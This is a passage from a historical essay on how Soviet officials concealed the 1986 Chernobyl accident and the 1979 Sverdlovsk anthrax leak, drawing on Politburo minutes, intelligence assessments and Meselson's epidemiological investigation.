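Just before 7 a.m. on Monday 28 April, workers arriving at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden began setting off its radiation monitors. The managers assumed that their own plant had leaked, and their head of information said so on national radio. Then staff found radioactive iodine in rainwater that had collected in a boat two or three kilometres away. The meteorologist Christer Persson told the Kyiv Post that he heard the news at lunchtime and used a research model to trace the air back to the south-western Soviet Union. A defence researcher who normally monitored nuclear tests concluded that the material had come from a power station.

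Sweden's embassy in Moscow told the Soviet authorities that a severe accident had probably happened. They denied it. The Swedes tried again in the afternoon and still got no confirmation. The denials made even Persson begin to fear that he had miscalculated and caused a political crisis.

The Politburo met the same day. Dolgikh gave a muddled account, saying that all the work at the station had followed the regulations but that the fourth unit was lost and would have to be buried. Ryzhkov added that the radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius, the capital of Soviet Lithuania, on Sunday. Vadim Medvedev, a party secretary, took notes under the heading *Политбюро, 28 апреля 1986 года* (1986). He found the information alarming but scanty, and wrote that it gave a false idea of the scale of the accident.

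No speaker in the National Security Archive's minutes argued for silence. Gorbachev said that the government must not delay a statement, and Alexander Yakovlev, a reformist party secretary, said the sooner the better. At 9 p.m., about 68 hours after the explosion, a television newsreader read a five-sentence statement. It acknowledged an accident, help for the victims and a government commission, and it called the reactor "damaged", though the leaders knew it was lost. It omitted the date, the radiation, the evacuation and the cloud.

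Hushtyn (2021), in *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened*, reports that Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden threatened to go to the IAEA. The minutes make this doubtful. Nobody at the session mentioned Sweden, and Dobrynin spoke of foreign detection as still to come. Dolgikh's latest readings were from 9 a.m., several hours before Persson started his calculation. The leaders had probably agreed to announce the accident before the Swedish inquiries reached them, though the inquiries may well have hastened the announcement. If so, Soviet officials were denying the accident to Swedish diplomats on the day that the Politburo decided to admit it. The officials may not have known about it or may have lacked permission to say so, and the Swedes could not tell which.

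Dobrynin was also wrong about who would notice the accident. The CIA learned of it only on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement, according to a declassified memo to the agency's director summarised by the National Security Archive.

### Three messages

On Tuesday morning Dolgikh gave the Politburo a far grimmer report. *Notes from the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov* (Vorotnikov, 1986) records that Dolgikh called the situation catastrophic and said the reactor was practically destroyed and throwing out graphite. That same day the leaders approved a telegram telling their allies that an accident in one of the rooms of a power unit had damaged part of the building and caused "some leak" of radioactive substances. This is the strongest evidence of deliberate deception at the top, because the same people heard Dolgikh's report and approved the telegram.

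Ryzhkov had suggested separate messages for the Soviet public, the socialist countries and the West. The National Security Archive's *Session of the CC CPSU Politburo Operational Group* (1986), the minutes of the crisis group he led, lists a text for each. The collection of Politburo papers includes the telegram to the allies and, from the following day, the text for the Soviet press and a follow-up message for Western governments.

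| Audience | Approved | What the text contained |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist allies | 29 April | Part of the reactor building destroyed; some people evacuated; contamination spreading west, north and south, slightly above permitted levels |
| Soviet press | 30 April | Radiation falling; 2 dead and 197 taken to hospital; farms and factories working normally; Western reports of thousands dead untrue |
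| Western governments | 30 April | Radiation falling; no need for foreign help; no complaints from foreigners in the Soviet Union |

All three texts were reassuring and omitted the fact that the reactor had been destroyed. The telegram to the allies described where the contamination was spreading, but the text for the Soviet press did not. Ambassadors were to add that the United States and several West European governments would receive similar information. Fidel Castro was on the list to receive the details of the spread, while the press text withheld them from people in Belarus, just north of the station, who had more use for them. Citizens of allied countries were not necessarily told either. Poland's state news agency relayed the Soviet bulletins, and most Poles heard about the disaster from Western radio, according to Polskie Radio's *How Poland's state news agency soft-pedaled Chernobyl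 disaster under communist rule* (2026).

The leaders revealed their reasons in asides. At a leadership meeting on 29 April, Gorbachev said that the more honest they were, the better. Moments later, according to minutes quoted by Hushtyn, he wanted the announcement to mention that the station had been shutting down for scheduled maintenance, to avoid casting doubt on Soviet equipment. Medvedev's notes from that day have him concluding that people, not machinery, were probably the cause, more than two months before the investigators reported.

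*CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986* (Chernyaev, 1986) records that Gorbachev wanted to tell allied leaders the truth at a coming summit, which the Soviet newspapers had not done, because their countries were building nuclear stations to Soviet designs.

Other officials worried about looking weak. Ryzhkov advised against organising public donations or an extra day's work for the relief effort, because this might suggest that the accident had strained the economy. When France offered a railway carriage equipped to measure radioactivity in people's bodies, the health minister warned that it might also contain spying equipment, and the leaders turned it down.

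Soviet officials expected the West to exploit the accident, with some reason. The Crises Research Project's *Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* reproduces part of a 3 May telegram in which State Department officials told the secretary of state that the United States could benefit from Soviet difficulties. But they advised caution and thought a display of prompt American disclosure would make the contrast with Soviet secrecy clear enough.

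### May Day

On 30 April the wind began to carry radioactive material towards Kyiv, about 130 kilometres south of the station. At 7 a.m. on 1 May, meteorologists there measured between 550 and 1,200 microroentgens an hour, compared with a safe background level of up to 20. About 120,000 people still marched in the May Day parade. Volodymyr Shcherbytsky, the head of the Ukrainian party, brought his grandchildren. Witnesses later gave second-hand accounts that he had wanted to cancel the parade and that Gorbachev had threatened to expel him from the party.

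Gorbachev admitted long afterwards that the parades had been a mistake, and said that the leaders still lacked a full picture on 1 May. This is partly true, since the first contamination map, which they had seen two days earlier, extended only four or five kilometres from the station. But they knew by then that the reactor was destroyed, and the authorities in Kyiv acted as if they suspected danger. They washed the streets and cut the parade from its usual five hours to 80 minutes.

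The parade probably did less physical harm than its reputation suggests. At the highest of those readings, 80 minutes outdoors gives about 1.6 milliroentgens, as much as three or four days at the top of the safe range. This figure excludes the dust that marchers breathed in. Milk was a bigger problem, because it carried radioactive iodine into children's thyroid glands. The head of the state agriculture committee warned the Politburo about this on 8 May, and reported that almost no milk in the Gomel region of Belarus was fit to drink fresh. In a secret 1987 letter, Ukraine's health minister reported that 2,600 children had thyroid doses above 500 rem. Jarošinskaja (2006), in *Lüge-86*, notes that even by cautious medical estimates, the risk of thyroid cancer is high from 100 rem. Nobody knows how many of these children a prompt warning about milk would have protected.

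Some local officials tried to protect people without telling them why. On 30 April the Gomel regional council ordered the three districts nearest the station to hand out potassium iodide, which keeps radioactive iodine out of the thyroid, and to keep children indoors, but it did not explain what had happened.

The silence also caused the panic it was supposed to prevent. Gubarev blamed the fear in Kyiv chiefly on the lack of information about radiation in the city. Ukrainian leaders stayed off the air and waited for instructions from Moscow, while residents noticed that officials' families were leaving and that a thousand people were queuing at the party's ticket office. Gubarev found no such panic in the surrounding region, where the local party secretary kept district officials informed and they passed the news on. He was comparing a large city with small towns, so the difference may have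 had other causes, but he had seen both within a few days.

Gorbachev first spoke publicly about Chernobyl on 14 May, 18 days after the explosion. In his televised address, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)* (Gorbachev, 1986), he said that the country had for the first time really faced nuclear energy out of control. Six days earlier, the agriculture committee's report had drawn on what specialists had learned from the "East Urals radioactive trace", the fallout from a 1957 plutonium plant explosion that the government had never admitted.

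### Counting the sick

On 7 May *Pravda* reported that 204 people were in hospital with radiation sickness. The crisis group had received the same figure three days earlier, and had also learned that 64 of the 204 were children and that hospitals had admitted 1,882 people in all. By 6 May the group's count of radiation sickness cases had risen to 367. Officials had chosen to publish a real but outdated figure and leave out the more worrying ones.

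These figures are known because Jarošinskaja, a journalist who had become a member of the Soviet parliament, took the group's secret minutes from a safe in December 1991. The parliament's copying office had refused to copy them, so she photocopied them at the newspaper *Izvestia*. She kept one original in case anyone accused her of forgery.

On 8 May, the health ministry raised the permitted radiation dose for the public tenfold. On 12 May, 10,198 people were in hospital for examination or treatment, and hospitals then began discharging them in large numbers. Jarošinskaja sees the higher limit as a trick to hide the number of sick people. That may be too simple, since governments do relax dose limits in emergencies and only 345 of the patients had symptoms of radiation sickness.

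On 21 May 1986, the Soviet deputy health minister sent Ukrainian doctors a coded telegram about patients who had been exposed to radiation but showed no acute symptoms. He instructed the doctors to record a diagnosis of "vascular dystonia", a vague nervous complaint, and not to mention radioactivity. In 1987 military doctors received a similar instruction not to mention clean-up work at Chernobyl, or the doses received there, on sick notes. Falsifying a diagnosis is harder to defend than concealment that calms the public for a week, because it destroys evidence that a patient or researcher would need years later.

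The crisis group made an exception for Moscow's Hospital No. 6, agreeing to publish the number and condition of its patients because, according to the minutes, American specialists were working there. Officials were more truthful where outsiders could check, as the cost model would predict.

### The report to the Politburo and the report to Vienna

On 3 July Shcherbina presented the investigation's results to the Politburo. He put the operators' mistakes first and said that flaws in the reactor had turned them into a catastrophe (National Security Archive, *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986*, 1986). He described the main flaw as a "positive void coefficient". In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going, while the cooling water absorbs some of them. When the water boils, the steam absorbs fewer, so the reaction speeds up and boils more water. Shcherbina said that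 this effect was twice as strong in practice as the designers had projected, and that the control rods could increase it as they started to enter the core.

The leaders therefore heard about the rods more than seven weeks before Soviet experts left the problem out of their report in Vienna, so ignorance at the top does not explain the omission, whoever decided on it. The report's emphasis on operator error was closer to the commission's findings, because it followed the commission's own ranking of the causes. Shcherbina listed running the reactor at very low power among the staff's violations, but he also mentioned that a rule requiring a shutdown below 700 megawatts was in force "now", which suggests that it was not in force at the time of the accident.

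The participants knew they would have to explain the accident to foreigners. Anatoly Mayorets, the energy minister, remarked that Western specialists had already modelled it. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986) has him asking whether the country should now "present lies to the IAEA". Gorbachev replied firmly that he wanted to inform the allies, the IAEA and the world honestly, and to keep only specifically military information secret, arguing in part that the West knew the facts anyway. He also told his colleagues not to hurry to publish anything about the session.

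Other parts of the state withheld information about the causes. A list of classified facts about the accident, issued on 8 July, began with information revealing its true causes. The Politburo's public statement later that month gave no details of how the explosion had happened, according to the newspaper report *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*. A Soviet expert had just told the press that the country would keep building such reactors, although Shcherbina had recommended starting no new ones.

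The documents don't show whether Gorbachev knew about the list or approved the omissions in Vienna. Officials may have overruled him in practice by classifying information before seeking approval, or he may have been less committed to openness than he claimed. The IAEA corrected the international account in its 1992 report, INSAG-7, six years after the Soviet leadership learned of the design flaws.

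### The accidents that nobody studied

In the five years before the disaster, Soviet nuclear power stations had 1,042 emergency shutdowns, 104 of them at Chernobyl. Few of these were dangerous, but two earlier accidents should have been a warning. Fuel channels failed inside RBMK cores at the Leningrad station in 1975 and at Chernobyl's first reactor in September 1982. The ministry's investigators never established the cause of the 1982 accident. The chief engineer lost his job and the director received a reprimand. Mayorets told the Politburo that the accident had released no radiation, but KGB files that Ukraine's security service published in 2021 describe a release.

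Bryukhanov, who had run the Chernobyl plant since 1970, told the Politburo that nobody at the plant had known about the Leningrad accident and that he hadn't known the reason for the 15-rod rule. During the test the reserve fell to between six and eight rods. An operator who mistakes a safety limit for an efficiency measure is more likely to break it, so this secrecy helped cause the disaster and made it harder to explain.

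Officials in Moscow knew more than they wrote down. Gennady Shasharin, the deputy energy minister for nuclear stations, told the July meeting that the staff had not known the reactor could run away. When somebody asked whether he had known the reactor was unreliable, he said yes, but that this was not on paper because the Academy of Sciences and others had resisted. A representative of the nuclear safety regulator admitted that specialists had known about the steam effect when they approved the design, and that his agency had never examined it properly.

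### Misled leaders or lying leaders?

In his defence, Gorbachev said the nuclear industry had deceived him. He told the July session that it had kept everything secret from the Central Committee, the party's governing body, and that party officials had not dared to look into it. The documents support him for the first day and a half of the accident. The reassuring reports exist, he acted as if he believed them, and the people who sent them had put themselves in danger.

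They support Gorbachev less well for the periods before and after that. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986) covers reports that the Central Committee wrote or received about the station from 1979 onwards. These reports may not have described the reactor's flaws, but the party evidently had information about the station. In July, Gorbachev demanded to know why "we" had first heard about the radioactive cloud from the Swedes, although his own prime minister had told him on 28 April that the cloud was over Vilnius.

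From 29 April onwards, the leaders' ignorance explains very little of the concealment. Dolgikh told them that the situation was catastrophic, and they then received daily hospital figures and, later, the commission's findings. Each time, they published something milder. Gorbachev also edited the press statement of 30 April by hand, striking out the word "already" from a sentence about patients who had left hospital.

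Plant managers misled Moscow over the first weekend, and Moscow misled almost everyone after it. The timing of this change is less certain than this suggests, because most of the Politburo's working minutes are still secret and Dworaczek had no access to any minutes of Shcherbina's commission, which made the decisions on site. Many of the notes that show Gorbachev calling for honesty also come from his own aide, Chernyaev.

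### A reactor from the weapons industry

Chernobyl was a power station, but its reactor design came from the nuclear weapons programme. The RBMK was a larger relative of the graphite reactors in which the Soviet Union made plutonium for weapons. Officials called those plutonium reactors "industrial". Shcherbina told the Politburo that a 1956 decision had settled the use of such reactors for power, and that planners had assumed the new reactors would be as reliable as the industrial ones. Yefim Slavsky, whose Ministry of Medium Machine Building ran the weapons programme, defended the design in July by pointing out that the first such reactor had worked for 30 years.

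The energy ministry's staff ran a reactor whose weaknesses Slavsky's ministry kept to itself. Dolgikh complained of that ministry's extreme secretiveness, and Ryzhkov said that officials had hidden past defects. Ryzhkov thought the trouble began when nuclear power expanded beyond Slavsky's ministry without keeping its discipline. A weapons programme that designs and operates its own equipment may avoid this gap between designers and operators, but it also has fewer outsiders to notice a fault.

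In most other respects a military accident would have been easier to hide. Chernobyl's fallout crossed several borders, and there was no treaty violation to conceal. The accident led that same year to a convention on notifying other states of nuclear accidents. Gorbachev's promise of openness explicitly excluded military matters. At the July session the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, mentioned that inspectors had found radiation problems on submarines and that the storage of nuclear warheads was not in good order. Under that exclusion, the public had no claim to hear about either. The new openness did not extend to Sverdlovsk, where officials still attributed the anthrax deaths to bad meat.

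## Sverdlovsk, 1979: hiding an accident that would expose a banned programme

The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was harder to admit than Chernobyl because it would have exposed a programme banned by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bars states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union ratified the convention in February 1975. Four months later a Soviet representative told the Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, that the country had no such weapons. At about the same time, the government was setting up Biopreparat, a huge network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly researched biological weapons.

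### What the treaty allowed

The Convention restricts germs by purpose and has no list of forbidden ones, so an army laboratory may keep anthrax, a bacterial disease mainly of livestock, to test a vaccine. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, conceded in a public 1986 report that peaceful and military research on diseases are almost impossible to tell apart.

Soviet officials could have admitted a leak and blamed it on vaccine research. When Russian journalists began asking questions in 1990, officials at the facility said they had been working on a vaccine in 1979 but claimed to know of no leak. They probably avoided admitting one because a leak that had killed dozens of people would have led other countries to ask how much anthrax the army was keeping and to request a visit.

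The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) explains that a party that suspected a violation could consult the other state or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The chance of exposure therefore depended mostly on what foreign spies and journalists could learn about a city few foreigners could enter.

### The leak

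The spores escaped on Monday 2 April 1979 from Compound 19, a closed military site in the south of the city. No foreigner has ever been inside, so accounts of the cause rest on interviews and hearsay. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, written by scientists who had examined tissue from the victims, the spores escaped because one shift took out air filters to check them and the next started work without knowing they were missing.

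Other versions also involve a filter. A retired counterintelligence officer said in a 1992 documentary that telephone intercepts showed a technician had failed to replace one. A retired general told the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1991 that, according to the KGB, somebody came in early and started work without switching the filters on. These accounts may not be independent, since at least two came from the security services. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later led the investigation of the outbreak, told Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that he did not know whether the filter story was true.

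It is also uncertain who told the first lie. In Scientific American's account, the commander of the compound informed the defence ministry in Moscow, which told him to keep quiet. Meselson thinks the lie began at the compound, because a general who had just killed dozens of Soviet citizens would be unlikely to report it to Moscow. Scientific American's account has somewhat better support, as it draws on interviews with colleagues of people who had worked inside the compound. Moscow found out in either case. American intelligence learned that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the city, and Boris Yeltsin later said that the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, had phoned Ustinov and ordered the production facilities there to close.

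### The right disease and the wrong source

People began to fall ill on 4 April. Their doctors did not know about the leak. Surgeons operated on the first two patients for a blocked intestine, and bacteriologists did not confirm anthrax until 10 or 11 April. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, the 1994 study by Meselson's team, lists at least 14 deaths by the end of 10 April.

From about that date a regional commission, whose members included the Soviet deputy health minister, Pyotr Burgasov, ran the response. The cover story of infected meat let doctors treat anthrax openly while hiding where it had come from. Posters and newspapers warned people about anthrax from uninspected meat and sick animals, and police at checkpoints burned meat coming in from the south. Medical teams visited patients' homes, disinfected kitchens and gave antibiotics to the rest of the household. Clinics in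 the worst-affected district offered vaccination to 59,000 people, and about 80 percent of them had at least one dose.

Some of the measures made little sense if the source was meat. In the same district, fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings, and workers asphalted several unpaved streets. Whoever ordered this may well have suspected that the spores had come through the air.

Local specialists did not believe the official explanation. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in the city, recalled in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* that he and his colleagues "all understood that this was utter nonsense". The timing and pattern of the cases pointed to a single release into the air, but they still spent months seizing and testing meat. KGB agents took medical records from his office and the hospitals,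 and ordered doctors to keep silent. CBS News reported that one victim's family watched his burial under police guard. Doctors told the family he had died of anthrax but not how he had caught it.

More people probably died because the army kept the leak secret, though nobody can say how many. Everyone who died had breathed in the spores on 2 April or very soon afterwards, but at least 27 of the 66 dead in the team's list did not fall ill until 12 April or later. Antibiotics work well against anthrax if treatment begins early. If the army had told doctors about the leak on the first day, the doctors would have had more than a week to treat these people before symptoms appeared. This would have been manageable because most victims had been in a narrow strip of the city.

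The false explanation did further harm by sending help to the wrong people. The earliest printed warning that Soviet officials later gave Meselson was about meat and was dated 14 April, when at least 30 people were already dead. Preventive antibiotics went to patients' families, although many patients had breathed in the spores at work. Eighteen of the 77 patients in the study worked at the same ceramics factory, so their workmates were probably in more danger than their relatives.

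### Questions from Washington

A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident in October 1979 and claimed that thousands had died. That month the CIA heard a similar rumour from an émigré, who put the deaths at 40 to 60, but it judged the evidence insufficient. Early in 1980 the newspaper named Sverdlovsk and described an explosion at a military site. American analysts then re-examined their satellite pictures and signals intercepts from spring 1979. Wampler and Blanton recount that the analysts found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19.

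In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that an accident at the facility had caused the outbreak. The committee thought the number of victims implied more anthrax than peaceful work would need. It also noted that Soviet authorities usually announced natural epidemics but had said nothing about this one. The committee thought it highly probable that the facility still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks, but found too little evidence that the site was currently producing them.

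The American ambassador raised the matter in Moscow on 17 March, while the Convention's members were holding their first review conference in Geneva. The next day a State Department spokesman told reporters about "disturbing indications" of a violation, a phrase that Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* presented as another mixed signal from an administration prone to overreacting. The Soviet government replied on 20 March, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) contains the text. The Soviet government described an ordinary outbreak among animals and an intestinal form of the disease in people who had eaten uninspected meat. It maintained that this had nothing to do with the Convention and accused the United States of trying to cast a shadow over the treaty. The Soviet diplomat who delivered the reply complained that everything the ambassador had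 told his ministry had been in the press within a day.

The US government privately asked for talks between medical and veterinary specialists. Within days, officials told a Boston newspaper that the government would reject the Soviet explanation outright (Beecher, 1980, *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim*). Britain was more cautious. In a parliamentary answer that April, a Foreign Office minister called some features of the reports "puzzling" and supported the American request for more information (Hansard, 1980). For the next six years Soviet officials gave almost none, arguing that a public health matter was purely internal and so fell outside the treaty's duty to consult.

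### Why good scientists believed the meat story

Early in 1980, the CIA asked for help from Meselson, who had helped persuade President Nixon to renounce biological weapons in 1969. He stayed with the agency's specialist, Julian Hoptman, and saw secret evidence, but was not convinced that there had been a military accident.

Meselson doubted an airborne release mainly because of the timing. Textbooks gave inhaled anthrax an incubation period of about a week, but people in Sverdlovsk had gone on falling ill for six weeks. A cloud of spores passes in a few hours, whereas infected meat can be refrigerated and eaten weeks later. American analysts had noticed the same problem and proposed two waves of infection, one from the air and a later one from cattle that the cloud had infected. Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax in the intelligence reports, which made him doubt their sources.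 The textbooks were wrong. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s had shown that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to appear, but nobody involved remembered them until later.

Two points besides the region's history of anthrax favoured the Soviet account. Much of the American evidence was second-hand, including the testimony of a doctor who had emigrated to Israel and had not treated any of the patients. Donald Ellis, an American physicist who had lived in the city with his family during the outbreak, had noticed nothing unusual, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed because he arrived only in mid-April, after the worst week.

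Reagan-era officials also damaged their own case by presenting Sverdlovsk together with a charge that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were attacking people with a toxin known as "yellow rain". Scientists, including Meselson, found that the evidence did not support that charge. The accurate accusation about Sverdlovsk then looked less credible because the same agencies had made the false yellow rain charge.

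The best clue available in 1980 was in a Soviet veterinary journal, which named villages where animals had died. Meselson located the villages and saw that four of them lay in a straight line, which he attributed to a road. He decided he had to visit the area, but a Soviet official withdrew support for the trip in 1983, after the Soviet air force shot down a South Korean airliner, and later requests also failed.

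Moscow offered a briefing instead, and in August 1986 four doctors who had worked on the outbreak, including Burgasov, spent three days answering Meselson's questions. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986), his notes on the meetings, records the doctors' count of 96 cases and 64 deaths. They attributed all of them to one 29-ton batch of animal feed, made from slaughterhouse waste at a plant outside the city. They said the plant had not sterilised the feed properly and had sold all of it between 25 and 29 March. Tests had supposedly found the same strain in the feed, the meat and the victims.

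The doctors' own figures had weaknesses. They estimated that hundreds or even thousands of people had eaten infected meat (Meselson wrote "how?" beside this), yet no two patients came from the same household. Families share meat, so one would expect several cases in the same household. Only one patient was a child, and two-thirds were male. According to a 1988 CIA report, Soviet doctors later explained the high proportion of males by saying that the man of the house gets the biggest portion.

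The explanation for the ceramics factory was also flawed. The doctors said the factory had received 15 carcasses on 8 April and sold the meat to its workers. But they also said that people fall ill three to five days after eating infected food, so this meat could not explain any illness that began before 11 April.

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning biologist, visited Moscow that October and found the Soviet account more convincing than Meselson did. Lederberg (1986), in *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance*, called it "very likely to be true" and dismissed most of the émigré testimony as hearsay. He still wanted the United States to press Moscow about its secret laboratories, but without using the epidemic as evidence. He linked the briefings partly to the greater openness that followed Chernobyl. That openness was real in other fields, and it probably made the false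 account of the epidemic easier to believe.

In April 1988 Soviet doctors presented the official explanation, with autopsy material, in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Meselson, who had arranged the tour, called their explanation "completely plausible". He now says he had no firm belief either way and had always thought a visit to Sverdlovsk essential. The CIA's analysts were not persuaded and subtitled their report "The Deception Continues". In a July cable, the State Department (1988) complained that Moscow was dealing mainly with private groups, while the report it had given the US government was two and a half pages long. In August the Soviet foreign ministry handed over a 21-page reply.

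The two sides' claims can now be compared with what investigators found in the 1990s.

| Question | US intelligence, about 1980 | Soviet account | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did people catch it? | From the air, then from meat | From meat and sick animals | From the air |
| What happened at Compound 19? | An accident, possibly an explosion | Nothing | A leak, with no sign of an explosion |
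| How many died? | Reports ranged from 40 to 2,000 | 64 | At least 66 |
| Who ran the response? | Almost entirely the army | Civilian health officials | Civilian health officials |

The Soviet account was more accurate than the American one about the deaths and the response, but false on the point that mattered to the treaty. An outsider who checked the details of the deaths and the response would have come to trust the account more. Meselson has since said that a careful design can make even a crazy story plausible.

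### The Kremlin keeps the story

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside. Soviet officials knew he could expose them, and internal papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how they reacted. A memo of 19 December 1989 records a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes for the outbreak, though it hints that the military site might have been involved.

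On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry circulated a draft resolution proposing to tell the West that the Sverdlovsk case was under investigation, and to exchange some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected five days later. He insisted that there had been no accident at the site and argued that an exchange would contradict all earlier Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister apologised for "unfortunate ambiguous wording" and dropped it. Two Central Committee staff members added that he had had no right to disclose such information.

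Yazov's second argument illustrates the trap described in the cost model. The government first lied about one accident, but by 1990 it had repeated the lie so often that admitting the truth would also have discredited ten years of diplomacy.

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors told the Soviet foreign ministry that they knew about a large secret programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, wrote to Gorbachev about it. Hoffman calls the letter very selective and treats it as evidence that Soviet officials lied to their own president. It is unclear how much Gorbachev knew before then. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, is harder to excuse. Officials met twice in July to draft what Shevardnadze would tell the American secretary of state, James Baker. Shevardnadze's notes for the August meeting included the sentence "We have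 no biological weapons." In his memoirs he alluded to an unpleasant story he did not wish to tell, and added that lying is always unproductive.

The military kept secrets even from the diplomats who had to defend it. Meselson told Statecraft that a Soviet official in Geneva had to report the location of Compound 19 to other members of the Convention, but the defence ministry would not give him the coordinates. The official asked Meselson, who had them from the CIA.

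### Mapping the victims

The Soviet press began to attack the official story in 1990, and in late 1991 Yeltsin ordered his adviser on ecology and health, Alexei Yablokov, to find out what had caused the epidemic. Meselson read about this and offered to help. His team arrived in June 1992, just after Yeltsin had blamed the military in a newspaper interview, citing the KGB. When the reporter asked why he had kept quiet, Yeltsin replied that nobody had asked him. Meselson recalls Yeltsin writing in his memoirs that he asked Andropov for the cause and got no answer. Yeltsin ran the region in 1979, and it remains unclear how far he was a victim of the cover-up and how far he took part in it.

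To prove the accident had happened, Meselson's team needed to know where the victims had been in the first week of April 1979, but the KGB had taken the hospital records. The government had used KGB files to draw up a list of 68 dead whose families would get compensation, and a member of parliament gave the team a copy. The team checked the list against gravestones, hospital lists and notes on 42 autopsies that local pathologists had kept. Preserved tissue from three people on the list did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and one unidentified victim was not on it, which is why some counts give 66 deaths and others 68.

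Jeanne Guillemin, a medical anthropologist and Meselson's wife, directed interviews with the families of 43 of the dead and with 9 survivors or their relatives. The most useful question was where the patient had worked.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* then combined three kinds of evidence. The first was a map of where patients had probably spent the day. It covered the 66 patients, dead and surviving, whose home and workplace the team knew. Fifty-seven fell within a narrow zone about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived there. Of the other six, three had jobs that might have taken them into the zone, such as driving a truck.

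Six villages south of the city had also reported anthrax in their livestock that April. All lay on the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres away. A vets' report from that village recorded the first two dead sheep on 5 April. For the feed story to be true, animals had to have fallen ill in March. Some papers mentioned earlier deaths, but the team found no documented diagnosis before 5 April.

The third was the wind. Five patients who neither lived nor worked in the area had attended army reserve classes there that began on the morning of 2 April. The first people fell ill on 4 April. Records from the city's airport show that between those dates the wind blew along the line only on 2 April, from early morning until evening. For the rest of the month, the wind came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of the readings.

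The different kinds of evidence, each suggestive alone, together make contaminated meat a very unlikely source, because people would have bought and eaten it all over the city, regardless of the wind direction. The pathologists had also concluded from the bodies that the victims inhaled the spores, as Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four doctors who had briefed Meselson in Moscow in 1986, was a co-author of the 1994 study.

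The study did not establish what the laboratory had been doing or what caused the leak. Meselson's estimate of the amount of anthrax released was small enough to be consistent with defensive research, but American weapons specialists ridiculed it as far too low. Insiders provided better evidence of the laboratory's purpose. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected to the United States, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and Yeltsin told President Bush that the accusations of a treaty violation were correct.

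### Later denials

Some Russian officials never accepted that the infection had come from the military site. In September 1992 the head of Yeltsin's committee on chemical and biological disarmament doubted it and promised a separate investigation, but its results had not appeared two years later.

General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the defence ministry, who said in 1998 that professionals laughed at the story, revived part of the meat explanation. He claimed that somebody had taken infected cow carcasses to a brick factory for burning and that the spores had gone up the chimney. He had also compared three explanations on a computer, and sabotage meant to discredit the institute scored highest. The 1994 study contradicts two of his arguments. He said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the compensation list includes five people who lived in Compound 19. He also said that a single release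 would have killed everyone within days, which repeats the old mistake about incubation.

Under Vladimir Putin, the denial became broader. According to Scientific American, the government maintains that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever had an offensive programme, which contradicts what Yeltsin told Bush.

### What the lie protected, and the cost

The cover-up protected the programme for more than a decade. After the accident, Moscow set up a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to replace the lost production. By the late 1980s the programme employed about 60,000 people, and American accusations had understated its size.

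The lie worked without ever convincing American intelligence. It only had to prevent proof and keep enough respected people in doubt that an accusation would look like Cold War propaganda. It also helped that the Convention provided for no inspections and that Washington never filed the formal complaint the Convention allows. In 1994, after the study appeared, The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab* reported an American official as saying that the formal question of a violation was still open.

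The effect on diplomacy is harder to measure. State Department historians say the discovery of the outbreak helped set back talks on chemical and biological weapons under President Carter. But the two governments were already deadlocked over inspections, which the Americans demanded and the Soviets refused, and reports of chemical attacks in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia also hurt the talks. The outbreak strengthened the American case for inspections and gave Moscow another reason to refuse them.

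The concealment also led Western analysts to speculate, wrongly, that Soviet scientists had altered the bacteria to make them deadlier. Researchers could not rule this out until 2016, when they published the strain's full genome from victims' tissue and found no sign of engineering.

Mistrust lasted even after the Soviet government began to open up. When British and American experts visited parts of the programme in January 1991, they left more suspicious than they had arrived. By 2001 the bereaved families of Sverdlovsk had apparently still not received the higher pensions that Yeltsin had promised.

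## Accidents hidden by democracies, and rivals who kept quiet

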